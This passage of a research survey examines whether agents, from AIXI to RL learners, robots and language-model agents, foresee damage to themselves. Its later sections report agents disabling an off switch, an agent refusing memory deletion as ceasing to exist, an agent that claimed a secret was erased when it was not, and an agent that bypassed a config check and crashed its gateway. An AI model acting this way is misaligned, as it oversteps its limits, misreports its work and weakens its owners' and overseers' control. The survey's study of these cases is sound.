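Clinical reports describe similar injuries. Congenital insensitivity to pain is a rare inherited condition, and people with one form of it, CIPA, also cannot sweat. *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis*, a report on two siblings with CIPA, describes a nine-year-old girl whose elbow had been deformed for five years without hurting. It also attributes many of these patients' wounds to curiosity, a motive similar to Yudkowsky's "just to see what happens". *Conservative Treatment or Surgical Treatment* (Yu, Tu and colleagues, 2020) follows a child who came to the clinic with five painless leg fractures in two years. *Recurrent Osteomyelitis in a Paediatric Patient with a Novel NTRK1 Mutation* reports that doctors in Latvia recommended amputating a three-year-old girl's leg after repeated fractures and several operations.

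Many of these patients hurt themselves by accident. *Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children* covers ten children treated at two Paris hospitals between 2010 and 2024, six of them with congenital insensitivity to pain. Their injuries typically followed minor accidents that nobody noticed at the time. A child who does not know that her ankle is broken will keep walking on it, even if she understands that she needs it to walk.

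*Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* cites earlier observations that nearly 20 per cent of children with CIPA died before the age of three, and says that outcomes have since improved considerably with earlier diagnosis and closer monitoring. But children with CIPA also cannot sweat and can die of overheating, so this figure does not measure how many die because they feel no pain.

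Some patients may also injure themselves partly because intellectual disability keeps them from understanding the danger. *Update Review and Clinical Presentation in Congenital Insensitivity to Pain and Anhidrosis* (Pérez-López, Cabrera-González and colleagues, 2015) counts intellectual disability among the three findings that define CIPA. But *Neglected painless wounds in a child with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Akhaddar and Malih, 2014) describes a boy of 13 whose mental development was normal and who had still injured himself since his first years, losing a toe and part of a finger. The injuries can also continue into adulthood. *Total hip arthroplasty in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Erdil, Bilsel and colleagues, 2012) describes a woman of 37 who had broken bones in her legs several times and sought treatment for painless swellings and a limp.

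Case reports cannot show how much harm such patients learn to avoid, because doctors write these reports about people who have been hurt. Even estimates of how common CIPA is range from 1 in 25,000 people to 1 in 125 million. Pérez-López and colleagues consider prevention the only treatment. This suggests that patients and their families can deliberately do some of what pain does automatically, but it does not show how well they succeed.

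The cases still weaken Hutter's comparison. People who cannot feel pain have no obvious reason to hold unusual beliefs about the soul, yet they injure themselves far more than other people do. If pain protects people this well, it would have protected our dualist ancestors even if their dualism had been dangerous, so their survival is poor evidence that it was harmless. The injuries are not evidence against dualism either, because a child who bites her fingers is not relying on a belief that she will outlive her body. Separating the effect of dualism from the effect of pain would require comparing people who cannot feel pain and believe in a soul with people who cannot feel pain and do not.

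The second reader set aside Lesch-Nyhan disease, a genetic disorder in which people compulsively bite their lips and fingers. These patients do feel pain, and many ask others to restrain them because they know what they are about to do. They are not mistaken about the world, so better beliefs about their bodies would not help them. Their condition resembles action corruption more than the anvil problem, since their hands and jaws do something they would not choose.

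Wyeth replied that neither he nor Hutter meant to argue that humans stay safe without pain. He thought it wise to give AIXI an equivalent of pain, such as the bodily sensors he had proposed. Without one, engineers would have to keep AIXI from damaging itself until it had learned enough to protect its hardware. He thought that after that point, a sufficiently intelligent and single-minded agent would not behave like the people in the reader's examples. It would gain nothing by impressing friends, and if it needed its feet to earn rewards, it would have a reason to inspect them.

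No patient in these reports is an agent of that kind, so the cases cannot refute him. But his reply now depends on AIXI learning what would happen to its rewards if its hardware broke, rather than on the human precedent, and his critics dispute that AIXI would learn this.

### Believers who wanted to die

The first reader also doubted that belief in a soul had been as harmless as Hutter suggests. The reader thought early Christianity had to declare suicide a sin because it otherwise offered an obvious shortcut to heaven. A convert could be baptised, which removed all earlier sins, and then die before committing new ones.

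Invented numbers can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose a newly baptised man is certain of heaven if he dies today, and believes that each further year of life brings a 1 per cent chance of a sin that will bar him from heaven. If he expects to live another 40 years, his chance of heaven is $0.99^{40}$, or about 67 per cent. If he values heaven far more than anything on earth, he does best to die at once. A rule that people who kill themselves forfeit heaven reverses the result, but it does not cover being killed by someone else. The reader noted that some believers went on to provoke the Roman authorities into killing them.

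Most believers plainly did not act on this reasoning, and the reader gave no figures for those who did. But unlike in the case of the patients who feel no pain, the belief itself gives people a motive to destroy themselves. The remedy was a further belief about what happens to people who kill themselves. It had the same weakness as Xia's plan to punish AIXI for approaching known dangers, because it protected people only from acts that someone had thought to forbid.

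Wyeth answered that AIXI does not believe in heaven, and that it would treat the end of its percepts as a reward of 0 forever. He was unsure whether AIXI would expect its percepts to end when its body was destroyed, but thought it would under some conditions.

This answer is only partly reassuring, because some of AIXI's hypotheses predict the highest rewards after its body is destroyed, and experience could in principle increase their weight. Hutter expects that an AIXI whose teachers had convinced it of an eternal heaven would probably kill itself. For humans and AIXI alike, a dualist's safety depends on what it expects to happen after death.

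### Surviving without a concept of death

Small children are closer than adults to an agent that has never heard of death. *Children's and adults' understanding of death*, by Panagiotaki, Hopkins and colleagues, divides the biological concept into five facts: everyone will die, all living things die, death is permanent, it ends every bodily and mental function, and it results from a breakdown of the body. According to the paper's summary of earlier research, children as young as five understand that death is inevitable and permanent. Most begin to understand that it applies to all living things and ends all functions at about six or seven, and they typically do not understand what causes human death until they are eight to ten.

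Some five-year-olds do not even understand that death is permanent. *Research on the development of the concept of death in children* found that 67.8 per cent of five- and six-year-olds fully understood this permanence and 30.4 per cent had an immature idea of it. Some in the second group thought that medicine or a magic spell would bring a dead person back. Yudkowsky attributes a similar error to AIXI, complaining that its mathematics treats every loss as recoverable.

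Most children with this belief survive, which supports part of Hutter's argument. An agent can avoid fatal accidents for years without knowing that death is permanent or even what it is. But these children also feel pain, are afraid of many things, and have adults who hold their hands beside a busy road. In Wyeth's plan for training AIXI, the engineers have a role similar to that of the adults.

Children then learn about death from the deaths of others and from what people tell them. *Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar* (Astuti and Harris, 2008) describes this among the Vezo, a fishing people on the island's west coast. Toddlers play with small live fish until the fish stop moving, and older siblings explain that a dead fish does not move and that they can now eat it. When a parent dies, adults make even very young children look into the open coffin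 and tell them that this is their mother or father, who is dead and whose name they must never call again.

A child can know all this without knowing that he will die too. *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death* lists this further knowledge, "personal mortality", as a separate part of the scientific concept of death. A child can infer it by noticing that he is the same kind of creature as those who have died. Bensinger says AIXI cannot make this inference about its own computation.

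### What people expect to survive death

Hutter's comparison assumes that people in the past were dualists. Many people say that the mind outlives the body, but psychologists disagree about how early and how firmly they believe it. The psychologists Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund showed children a puppet play in which an alligator eats a mouse, then asked what the dead mouse could still do, think and feel. Children accepted that the mouse's body had stopped working sooner than they accepted that its thoughts and emotions had ended. Bering and his colleagues took such findings as a sign that people naturally imagine the dead as having minds, without needing a religion to teach them this.

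If that were so, the youngest children should be the most likely to believe in a surviving mind, and the belief should weaken as they learn biology. Astuti and Harris tested this with 46 Vezo adults and 56 Vezo children and adolescents aged 8 to 17. They told each person a story about a man's death and asked seven questions about his body, such as whether his heart still beat, and seven about his mind, such as whether he still knew his wife's name. On average, the younger group said 5.2 of the seven mental functions had stopped, and the adults only 4.3. The two groups hardly differed about the body. In a second study, seven-year-olds consistently said that both bodily and mental processes end at death, while five-year-olds showed no consistent pattern.

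These results suggest that among the Vezo, belief in a surviving mind grows as people take on duties towards their ancestors. Panagiotaki and colleagues interviewed 93 British children aged 4 to 11 and 43 adults, and found something similar. By the age of ten, many children mixed biological with religious or spiritual explanations, and those whose parents held religious or spiritual beliefs were more likely to do so. The adults instead explained death biologically and the afterlife supernaturally. *The coexistence of natural and supernatural explanations across cultures and development* (2012), a review of research on death, illness and the origin of species, also concludes that supernatural explanations often become more common with age.

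Astuti and Harris told half of the participants a story about a man's illness and his corpse, and the other half a story about a man whose family had built him a tomb, which is where the Vezo attend to their ancestors. After the corpse story, 46 per cent of the children and 35 per cent of the adults said that all 14 functions had stopped. After the tomb story, only 4 per cent of the children and 17 per cent of the adults did. The Vezo therefore seem to have two ideas of death, and the situation influences which one they use. A person at the edge of a cliff may well be thinking of a corpse rather than an ancestor, although the experiment did not test this.

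In the largest of these studies, *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues asked 10,195 adults in 24 countries about a woman who has just died and her grandson Bill. Of these, 59 per cent said she still loved Bill, 42 per cent that she still wanted to talk to him, and 42 per cent that she still knew his favourite food. Fewer thought she could hear his voice (33 per cent), had a working brain (11 per cent) or could be hungry (5 per cent). In 19 of the 24 countries, the most common response was to answer no to all six questions. The researchers recruited many participants through universities and online panels, so the figures for whole countries are rough.

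People's stated beliefs did not always match their answers. About three quarters expressed at least some belief in life after death, but roughly a quarter of those believers said that none of the six states continued. An earlier study by Bering found that more than half of the people who denied an afterlife still attributed thoughts or emotions to the dead. In the 24 countries, about 23 per cent of those who denied an afterlife said that at least one state continued. This lower figure gives weaker support for an instinctive dualism, though the two studies asked different questions.

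If people first learn that death ends everything and only later add a surviving soul, they are poor stand-ins for AIXI, because they have a correct belief about their bodies to fall back on. AIXI has to build any substitute for that belief out of hypotheses about its percepts. The studies also record what people say about characters in stories. They do not compare accident rates between people who expect an afterlife and people who do not, so they cannot show whether the belief makes anyone less careful.

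### How a soul differs from AIXI's policy

People who believe in the soul usually expect to lose a great deal at death. Most people in the 24 countries thought the dead woman could not hear, and hardly anyone thought she had a working brain. She might still love Bill, but she could no longer walk in the park with him or cook for him. If AIXI likewise expected that after the anvil its camera would show nothing and its actions would have no effect, and its rewards were non-negative, it would avoid the anvil. Human dualists already expect such losses, but AIXI's dualism neither implies this expectation nor rules it out.

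People have also generally thought that the mind can be harmed. The Vezo word *say*, which Astuti and Harris tentatively translate as "mind", refers to a capacity for sensible behaviour that grows as a child gets older. Someone who behaves oddly has a sick *say* or has lost it. A person with this view can expect a fever or a blow to the head to make him choose badly, and can worry about it in advance. AIXI can anticipate that kind of harm only if one of the environments it considers imitates the harm from outside. Many religions also hold that the soul can suffer and face judgment, so believers have something to fear even after death.

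People also differ from AIXI in what they start with. Living people, like AIXI, have only ever observed their own survival. But they inherit fears shaped by natural selection, because people without those fears more often died before having children. AIXI starts with a preference for short programs, which no such selection has shaped. Its designers could make up for some of this by giving it books and recordings about the deaths of people and the failures of machines, but it would still have to connect those deaths and failures with itself.

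Human experience therefore supports the claim that agents with false or missing beliefs about their own minds can avoid most fatal accidents if they have other protection. It does not show how dangerous the false beliefs would be without that protection, because almost every human dualist has had pain, inherited fears, careful parents and familiarity with dead bodies.

The comparison may also favour one version of AIXI over the other. Wyeth asked whether people remember their past choices themselves or only what they perceived of them, such as the words they heard themselves say and the objects they saw their hands pick up. He cites experiments in which psychologists could predict people's decisions before those people knew they had decided. He therefore suspects that memory stores only the perceived actions, and that people reconstruct the choices behind them when they look back. Hardened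 AIXI reconstructs its past choices in much the same way. Wyeth says this argument is far from rigorous. If it is right, the human precedent does not support the simpler version, which trusts its recorded actions.

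## Self-damage in trained reinforcement learners and robots

AIXI plans as though it will take the best action at every later step. Several algorithms in everyday use make much the same assumption, so researchers can observe its effects. These algorithms are far simpler than AIXI and have no hypotheses about the world from which they could build a substitute for self-knowledge. Researchers can therefore use them to test one part of Yudkowsky's argument separately from the rest.

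### The cliff walk

Q-learning, which dates from 1989, is the closest analogue. It stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it moves that estimate towards a target, which consists of the reward $r$ just received plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. A related algorithm called Sarsa differs only in how it values that next state:

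$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

In Sarsa, $a'$ is the action the agent takes next. Q-learning instead uses the best available action, as AIXI's formula does, regardless of what the agent does next. Q-learning is called off-policy because it learns about a policy other than the one it is following, while Sarsa is on-policy.

A standard textbook example shows what this does. An agent has to cross a grid, and a cliff runs along the shortest route. Each move costs 1, and stepping off the cliff costs 100 and sends the agent back to the start. To keep exploring, the agent picks a random direction 10 per cent of the time. Q-learning learns to walk right along the edge, which would be the best route for an agent that never slipped. But one random move in four goes over the edge, so every step there carries a 2.5 per cent risk,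 and ten steps carry a risk of

$$1 - 0.975^{10} \approx 22\%$$

Sarsa learns a longer route away from the edge and earns more during training.

An example with invented values for a single square shows where the difference comes from. The best move from the next square is worth −10, and stepping off the cliff from there is worth −110. Without discounting, Q-learning's target is always −1 − 10 = −11. Sarsa's target is −111 on the 2.5 per cent of occasions when the agent slips, so it averages −13.5 if the other random moves do no harm. Over ten squares the gap comes to about 25 points, which is more than the agent would lose by taking a detour of several steps.

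More falls do not correct Q-learning's mistake. The agent has already fallen many times and correctly estimates the value of stepping off the cliff, but it values the route along the edge as if it will never take that step. The mistake disappears only if the exploration rate gradually falls to zero, because the agent then does take the best action each time, and both algorithms end up taking the route along the edge. An agent with a crushed processor cannot come to behave as its value estimates assume.

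### Whisky and gold

The cliff walk includes random moves from the start, and the agent can't make them more frequent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduces a test in which the agent's own actions can cause such moves. The paper presents the test as a case where the usual strict separation of agent and environment fails.

The agent walks across a small grid to a gold coin, which gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. On the way, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for a reward of 5, but this raises the share of its moves that are random from 20 to 90 per cent. The agent can see whether it has drunk the whisky, so it could in principle adapt.

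Suppose a sober agent needs 10 steps to reach the gold and a drunk one needs 60. Staying sober then earns 50 − 10 = 40, and drinking earns 5 + 50 − 60 = −5. Q-learning values the drink as if the agent would still walk straight to the gold afterwards, so it estimates that drinking adds 5 points.

Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a neural-network algorithm based on Q-learning, for a million steps, and it drank the whisky. When they replaced its update rule with Sarsa's, it learned to walk around the whisky. The test did not apply to a third algorithm, A2C, because it had no exploration rate for the whisky to raise.

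The failure depends on how many real steps of reward Rainbow adds up before it uses the best-case estimate. It normally adds up several, including steps the agent takes while drunk, and with three it quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The researchers reduced the number to one to get a clean comparison, so the result shows the effect of a pure form of the assumption, not how Rainbow behaves as designed.

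They thought the difference lay between off-policy and on-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this is not quite right. They described any interference with an agent's actions, a form of action corruption, by a function $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the body carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. The equation that Q-learning solves does not contain $\mathcal{P}_A$. They proved that if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, Q-learning converges to exactly the values that would be correct without interference.

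Sarsa has two versions in this setting, which agree as long as nothing interferes with the agent's actions. "Virtual" Sarsa estimates the value of the next state using an action drawn from the agent's own policy, while "empirical" Sarsa uses the action the body carries out. Both are on-policy, but only the empirical version takes the damage into account. Langlois and Everitt tested both on a smaller whisky grid, where drunken moves tended to lead away from the gold, along with an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward. In a second test, one square on the agent's path was an off switch with a 50 per cent chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent could disable the switch by first taking a detour to press a button.

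| Algorithm | How it values the next state | Drinks the whisky? | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | by the best action | yes | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | by an action from its own policy | yes | no |
| Empirical Sarsa | by the action the body carries out | no | yes |
| Evolution strategy | does not value single states | no | yes |

Every algorithm that avoided the whisky also disabled the off switch, because an algorithm that accounts for interference treats a person's interruption as one more thing that lowers its reward. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can make use of an agent that ignores interruptions, since it has no incentive to resist them. But such an agent will not detect or avoid damage to itself either.

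If the learner records the action it chose instead of the action its body carried out, the effect of the whisky becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the flask. Designers could do this for the whisky and not for the off switch, so that the learner avoids the flask without learning to avoid the off switch. Hardened AIXI relies on the same change. The method works for Q-learning only if the interference depends only on the current state and what the policy would do there, not on other parts of the policy.

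These experiments confirm that a learner can keep damaging itself indefinitely, despite having all the relevant evidence, because of what it assumes about its own later actions. Bensinger made this kind of claim about AIXI when he distinguished a bad prior from missing data. But the mistake in these experiments comes from particular update rules, and a small change removes it. AIXI, unlike Q-learning, also has hypotheses that can imitate such damage from outside the agent.

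The successful learners also benefited from resets. They trained for a million steps with at most 100 steps per episode, so they started again sober at least 10,000 times. In another of the 2017 tests, a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island, and entering the water breaks it and ends the episode. Rainbow and A2C both learned the way across, but each entered the water more than 100 times, whereas a physical robot would break the first time.

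Researchers still use the whisky and gold test. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes it in a set of tests for language-model agents. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes the flask to the agent only as an "item" worth 5 points, without mentioning random moves, so the agent has to discover the danger from experience.

### Agents that end their episodes early

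Some trained agents end their own episodes for a reason unrelated to how they represent themselves. Suppose that in the cliff walk a fall ended the episode and carried a penalty of only 1, like any other move. Crossing the grid in 13 moves would incur a penalty of 13, and stepping off at the first opportunity would incur far less, so a competent learner would step off the cliff.

*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of diagnostic tests, documents a case from imitation learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward function from demonstrations and then trains an agent on it. Many implementations wrongly assign a value of 0 to the end of an episode. If the learned rewards are all negative, 0 is better than the value of continuing, so the agent ends its episodes as soon as it can. If the rewards are all positive, the agent prolongs its episodes.

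The test for this fault, adapted from an example by Kostrikov and colleagues, has three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third, which ends the episode at once. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An implementation biased towards ending the episode does badly in the first version and very well in the second, whether or not it has learned anything from the demonstrations, so someone who ran only the second would think it had succeeded.

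In the version that gives a reward of −1, leaving early is the right choice because the agent correctly predicts that its rewards will stop and is better off without them. Martin and colleagues proved this dependence on the reward range for an ideal agent. If an implementation stops too early, the cause is a wrong number in the code, which a programmer can correct without giving the agent any information about its hardware. An agent that cuts its own run short is therefore evidence for the anvil problem only if it has also misjudged what the act would do to it.

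### AIXI approximations that can reach their own parts

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, experimented on an approximation of AIXI. They call an agent partially embedded if its actions can affect some of its own parts, such as its reward signal. Their agent plans by sampling possible futures and is placed in a grid with 7 to 20 squares on each side. It is given the layout at the start, except for the position of a dispenser that sometimes gives a reward.

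The grid also contains a blue tile that tampers with the agent, and the three researchers ran it in four versions:

- One sets the reward signal to about $10^{16}$, the largest whole number the software can handle safely.
- Another changes the reward function so that every state earns the maximum.
- A third replaces the agent's observations, so that it seems to be standing among reward dispensers wherever it goes.
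- The last has a similar effect but changes the rule that turns states into observations.

Agents with little computing power sometimes failed to find the opportunity. Once the researchers let the planner look far enough ahead, the agent consistently went to the blue tile.

This is wireheading, and the agent was right to expect more reward from it. All four versions of the tile change only what the agent perceives, which AIXI's hypotheses can describe, and leave the planner undamaged. The experiment shows that an approximation of AIXI can predict the effects of tampering with its inputs, but it does not show what the agent would do about a tile that damaged its planner. Majha and colleagues also discuss an agent that overwrites its stored beliefs or the routine that updates them, which would be closer to the anvil problem, but they did not simulate it.

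### Environments that simulate the agent

Samuel Alexander, who suggested the example of the robot at a nuclear accident, has studied another way in which an agent's workings can affect its reward. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021), the environment can run a copy of the agent and base rewards on what the copy does. This is similar to Omega's check of Rob's program in Soares's Botworld game.

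In their "Tempting Button" environment, the agent sees a button on a quarter of its turns. Pushing it pays +1 and leaving it alone costs 1. On the other turns, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment asks the copy what it would do if there were a button, and the agent loses 1 if the copy would push it and gains 1 if not. An agent that always pushes earns on average

$$0.25 \times 1 - 0.75 \times 1 = -0.5$$

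per turn, and one that never pushes earns +0.5. Each push is profitable when the agent makes it, but being the kind of agent that pushes is not.

The researchers ran four standard algorithms for 100,000 steps each. Q-learning averaged −0.45 and its neural-network version, DQN, −0.47. Two algorithms that adjust the policy directly, A2C and PPO, averaged −0.50 and −0.24. All four did worse than an agent that tossed a coin each time, which would average 0. They learned that pressing buttons brought rewards, but nothing in their training linked pressing buttons to the losses on the other turns.

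Alexander and colleagues also tried a modification called a reality check. Before acting, the agent checks whether it would have taken each action in its history. If it would not have taken one of them, it treats the history as unreal and from then on only repeats the action it would have chosen at the first step. This changes nothing in an ordinary environment, because the agent's history always matches its choices. In an environment that simulates the agent in invented situations, the simulated copy keeps repeating one action, so its behaviour and the resulting rewards are easy to predict.

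They tested this on a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. In one version, they penalised the agent whenever it acted differently from how it would have if all its past rewards had been 0. In another, they compared it with a copy that learned half as fast. In ten runs of 10,000 episodes each, DQN and PPO both did significantly better with the reality check.

The check resembles hardened AIXI's reconstruction of its past choices, but it would be a poor safeguard for a robot. If a loose wire once made the robot turn left when it had chosen right, its history would contain an action it would never have chosen, and it would then repeat a single action forever. Hardened AIXI would instead treat the mismatch as evidence about the wire.

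These environments read the agent's policy but never change it, so they cannot show how an agent would treat something that might damage it. They do show that standard algorithms can fail to learn a simple dependence on their own workings in 100,000 steps. To avoid destroying its hardware, an agent would have to recognise a dependence of that general kind before the accident.

### Robots that model their own bodies

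Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a four-legged robot that worked out its own structure by comparing its motor commands with its sensor readings. According to Machine Design's *Self-aware robot adapts to injury* (2007), it started with information about its parts but not about how they fitted together. The robot used the model it built to find a way to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, it revised the model and found a different gait.

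Earlier robots might have needed hundreds of thousands of movements to recover by trial and error. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover cannot safely do that, because it "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff". His robot began with a random five-second movement, such as lifting one leg and then another, and chose its tests to make as few movements as possible. The self-model made exploration safer by letting the robot test most candidate movements in simulation.

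The field has since divided into two approaches, which *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) compares. In self-modelling, the robot learns a model of how its damaged body moves and uses it to plan. This takes a lot of data but can cope with very large changes. In control adaptation, the robot searches for a movement that works without identifying what is broken. This often relies on the damaged robot still behaving roughly like a simulation of the intact one.

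Robots that adapt their control now need very few attempts. *Nine Trials to Recover* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a benchmark for damaged soft robots in which an algorithm starts from the robot's normal gait and gets nine trials to improve on it. It uses three trials for fixed tests and chooses the other six based on the results so far. It then uses the best gait it has measured, or the normal one if nothing was better. Each trial begins with a reset, so the benchmark leaves out the danger that worried Bongard.

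Newer self-models can also detect damage through a camera. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, describes a legged robot with twelve joints that learned to predict its own motion from a single camera on its body, without being told its shape. The robot can keep comparing its predictions with what it sees, and a lasting mismatch indicates that a part has broken. The survey also describes a humanoid that can pick out its own body among several others by matching what it sees with what it senses from its joints.

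The humanoid comes close to seeing itself as one thing among others of the same kind, which Bensinger says AIXI cannot do. A robot that recognises its own arm could learn from watching another robot's arm break. But the humanoid has identified the body that its commands move, and Bensinger's objection concerns the machine that computes those commands.

The models in this field represent a robot's body but not its controller. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) defines a self-model as a general-purpose representation of a robot's physical shape and structure. *Swarm-Inspired Generation of Collective Behaviors in Graph Dynamical Systems* (2026) represents a walking robot as a graph of connected legs that does not include the controller. When legs are removed from the graph, the controller switches from a six-legged gait to a five-legged and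 then a four-legged one, without retraining.

In some experiments, the computer is outside the robot's body. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) trains a model to predict how a vehicle will move with a punctured tyre, with a broken axle, or after a fall of 5 to 15 metres in simulation. The model receives a description of the damage in words. It runs on a separate graphics processor that communicates with the robot by radio, so a fall cannot damage the processor.

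A model of this kind has the same form as one of AIXI's environments, and both leave out the program that issues the commands. Robots of this design regularly cope with broken legs and axles, which supports the view that AIXI could model its own body from its observations. But this evidence does not cover the harder case of damage to the processor or memory.

Most of this research is also about recovering from damage, whereas the anvil problem is about foreseeing it. Bongard's robot, for example, had no reason to stop anyone from removing its leg. *OopsieVerse* (2026) could help with foreseeing damage. It adds a running record of damage to a robot simulator, with separate models for sources of harm such as impacts, heat and spilled water. It tracks the health of the robot and the objects around it by adding up the damage to each of their parts. Designers could turn this record into a penalty,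 much like the pain sensors Wyeth proposed, and train a robot to protect its arm before anything breaks.

A test closer to the anvil would apply Wyeth's training plan for hardened AIXI to a robot that carries its own computer.

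## Language-model agents and the machines they run on

Most AI agents now in use are language-model agents. Each consists of a language model, which produces text, and a program that carries out the commands in that text, such as deleting a file or sending an email. These agents sometimes damage the computers they depend on. Whether this resembles the anvil problem depends partly on what the damaged computer was doing for the agent.

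### Where the agent is computed

A language model is a neural network whose weights, often many billions of numbers, determine how it responds to a given text. The weights usually sit on the model provider's server. A program on the user's machine, often called a harness, sends the server a text containing the agent's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier commands. The server computes a reply, and the harness runs any commands in it, adds the results to the text and sends the updated text to the server. In the terms used for AIXI, the text is the history, and the weights supply the policy.

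If such an agent runs a command that erases the laptop its harness is on, it loses its tools and files, but its weights stay the same and the server can still answer requests as well as before. The comparison with a video-game player outside the game therefore partly fits this agent.

The comparison fails for memory, because a player remembers the game even if his character is hit on the head, whereas the model's weights retain nothing between requests. The harness has to supply the history each time, often from files on the local machine. If the agent corrupts those files, the same policy receives a different history, as happened to the robot that forgot the safe's combination after passing a magnet.

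It also fails when an agent can reach the machine it runs on. Some people run a model with published weights on their own computer, where one careless command from the agent could delete the weights or use up the memory the model needs. An agent working inside an AI company might have access to its own server or to the code that trains the next version of its model. For these agents, a command could do what the anvil does in Yudkowsky's example.

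Even a distant server can affect an agent in ways the agent does not understand. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports on six agents that twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break. When a researcher asked one of them, Quinn, which used the model Kimi K2.5, about politically sensitive subjects, its replies broke off in mid-sentence with an "unknown error", which Shapira and colleagues attribute to the model's provider. When the researcher asked Quinn to help debug the error, it started its summary of the sensitive subject again, and the reply broke off again.

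### Agents that disabled their own tools

The six agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to a computer and to messaging services. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality, instructions and long-term memory in text files and adds the main files to the model's input on every turn. The agent can edit all these files. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on a rented server, and there were few limits on what it could do there.

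An agent called Ash disabled its own email while trying to delete one message. A researcher who was not its owner had emailed it a made-up password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. After the researcher agreed, Ash checked again and then erased its email setup, losing access to its mail. The email containing the password was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, where Ash's owner found it.

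Ash's choice of words suggests that it expected to lose something and accepted the loss to keep the secret. It was wrong about the benefit, because it reported that the secret was gone when it had only removed its own means of reading it. Shapira and colleagues emphasise a different mistake, that Ash did not realise its owner would lose the use of the email too. They compare this with the frame problem, the old difficulty of getting a reasoning program to work out what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. Ash could make either mistake without thinking of itself as outside the world.

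Ash was more protective of its memory. It had published the names of six researchers without asking them, and one of them used this to demand larger and larger concessions. Ash removed the names from its memory file and agreed to leave the chat server. It also offered to delete the whole file but then refused, saying this would require it "to cease existing as a coherent agent". It kept refusing when another agent argued that losing one's memory is not the same as dying.

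On another occasion, Ash deleted the same file without resistance. A researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner and began giving orders. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent number did not match the owner's and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt. There Ash accepted the false identity and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The researcher was also able to change Ash's name and reassign administrative access.

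Ash could evidently describe what would be lost in the deletion, so a missing concept doesn't easily explain it. A model trained on human writing might produce such a description without being much influenced by it. But the simpler explanation is that Ash accepted the loss because it thought its owner wanted the deletion. If so, it was mistaken about who was giving the order, and better knowledge of its own hardware would not have helped.

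One of Ash's errors does resemble an assumption in AIXI's formula. After agreeing to leave, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it responded again whenever somebody new addressed it. It had no way to mute the channel or stop its own processing. Ash made promises as if it could control its later actions, much as AIXI plans on the assumption that its later actions will follow its policy.

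Another agent, Flux, read its own earlier posts in a chat channel, saw its user number on them, and concluded that a second copy of itself was writing. It began to publish its source code so that the two could compare. Ash was watching and described the mistake correctly but did not step in, and Flux worked it out after about six minutes. Flux understood that another machine might be running the same agent as itself, but it applied the idea wrongly. Bensinger says AIXI cannot use this idea when it watches a twin break. Flux's confusion did no lasting damage, but a similar mistake about files or processes could.

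An agent can also predict a harmful effect correctly and do nothing about it. A researcher asked Ash to keep updating a file and to check whether the file had gone stale. Ash started two background scripts that would run for ever. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted that the processes would waste resources and be hard to stop. It left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

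Shapira and colleagues looked for single examples of failure and did not estimate how often failures occur. The agents also withstood many attacks, and some researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The cases of self-damage all involve Kimi K2.5, so they provide little evidence about whether a stronger model would make the same mistakes.

### Agents that stopped their own process

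Reports of agents that crashed the program they were running on are mostly anecdotes. The most detailed is *I Broke the Gateway (Twice)*, a blog post written in the voice of an OpenClaw agent. The gateway is the part of OpenClaw that connects the model to its tools and messaging services, so the agent goes offline if the gateway stops.

According to *I Broke the Gateway (Twice)*, the owner asked the agent to pass a message from one messaging service to another, which OpenClaw's settings did not allow. After four failed attempts, the agent found a setting in the documentation that seemed to permit it. OpenClaw twice rejected the change as invalid. The agent then bypassed the check by writing the setting directly into the configuration file, and restarted the gateway, which crashed. The owner repaired the file, but the gateway crashed again within seconds because the agent's session still held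 the faulty setting and had put it back. The owner had to stop the gateway completely and remove eleven lines by hand.

This agent knew which file controlled its gateway but misjudged what its edit would do. Two days earlier, it had taken every agent on the system offline by editing OpenClaw's program files. Xia and Wyeth both hope that small, repairable accidents could teach AIXI to protect its hardware, but here one such accident did not prevent the next. The agent afterwards added a rule to its written operating procedures to stop and look up the correct format whenever a check rejects a change. The rule may help as long as the harness shows it to the agent, but it does not change the agent's weights. The story rests on the agent's own account, and its explanation of its actions may not be accurate.

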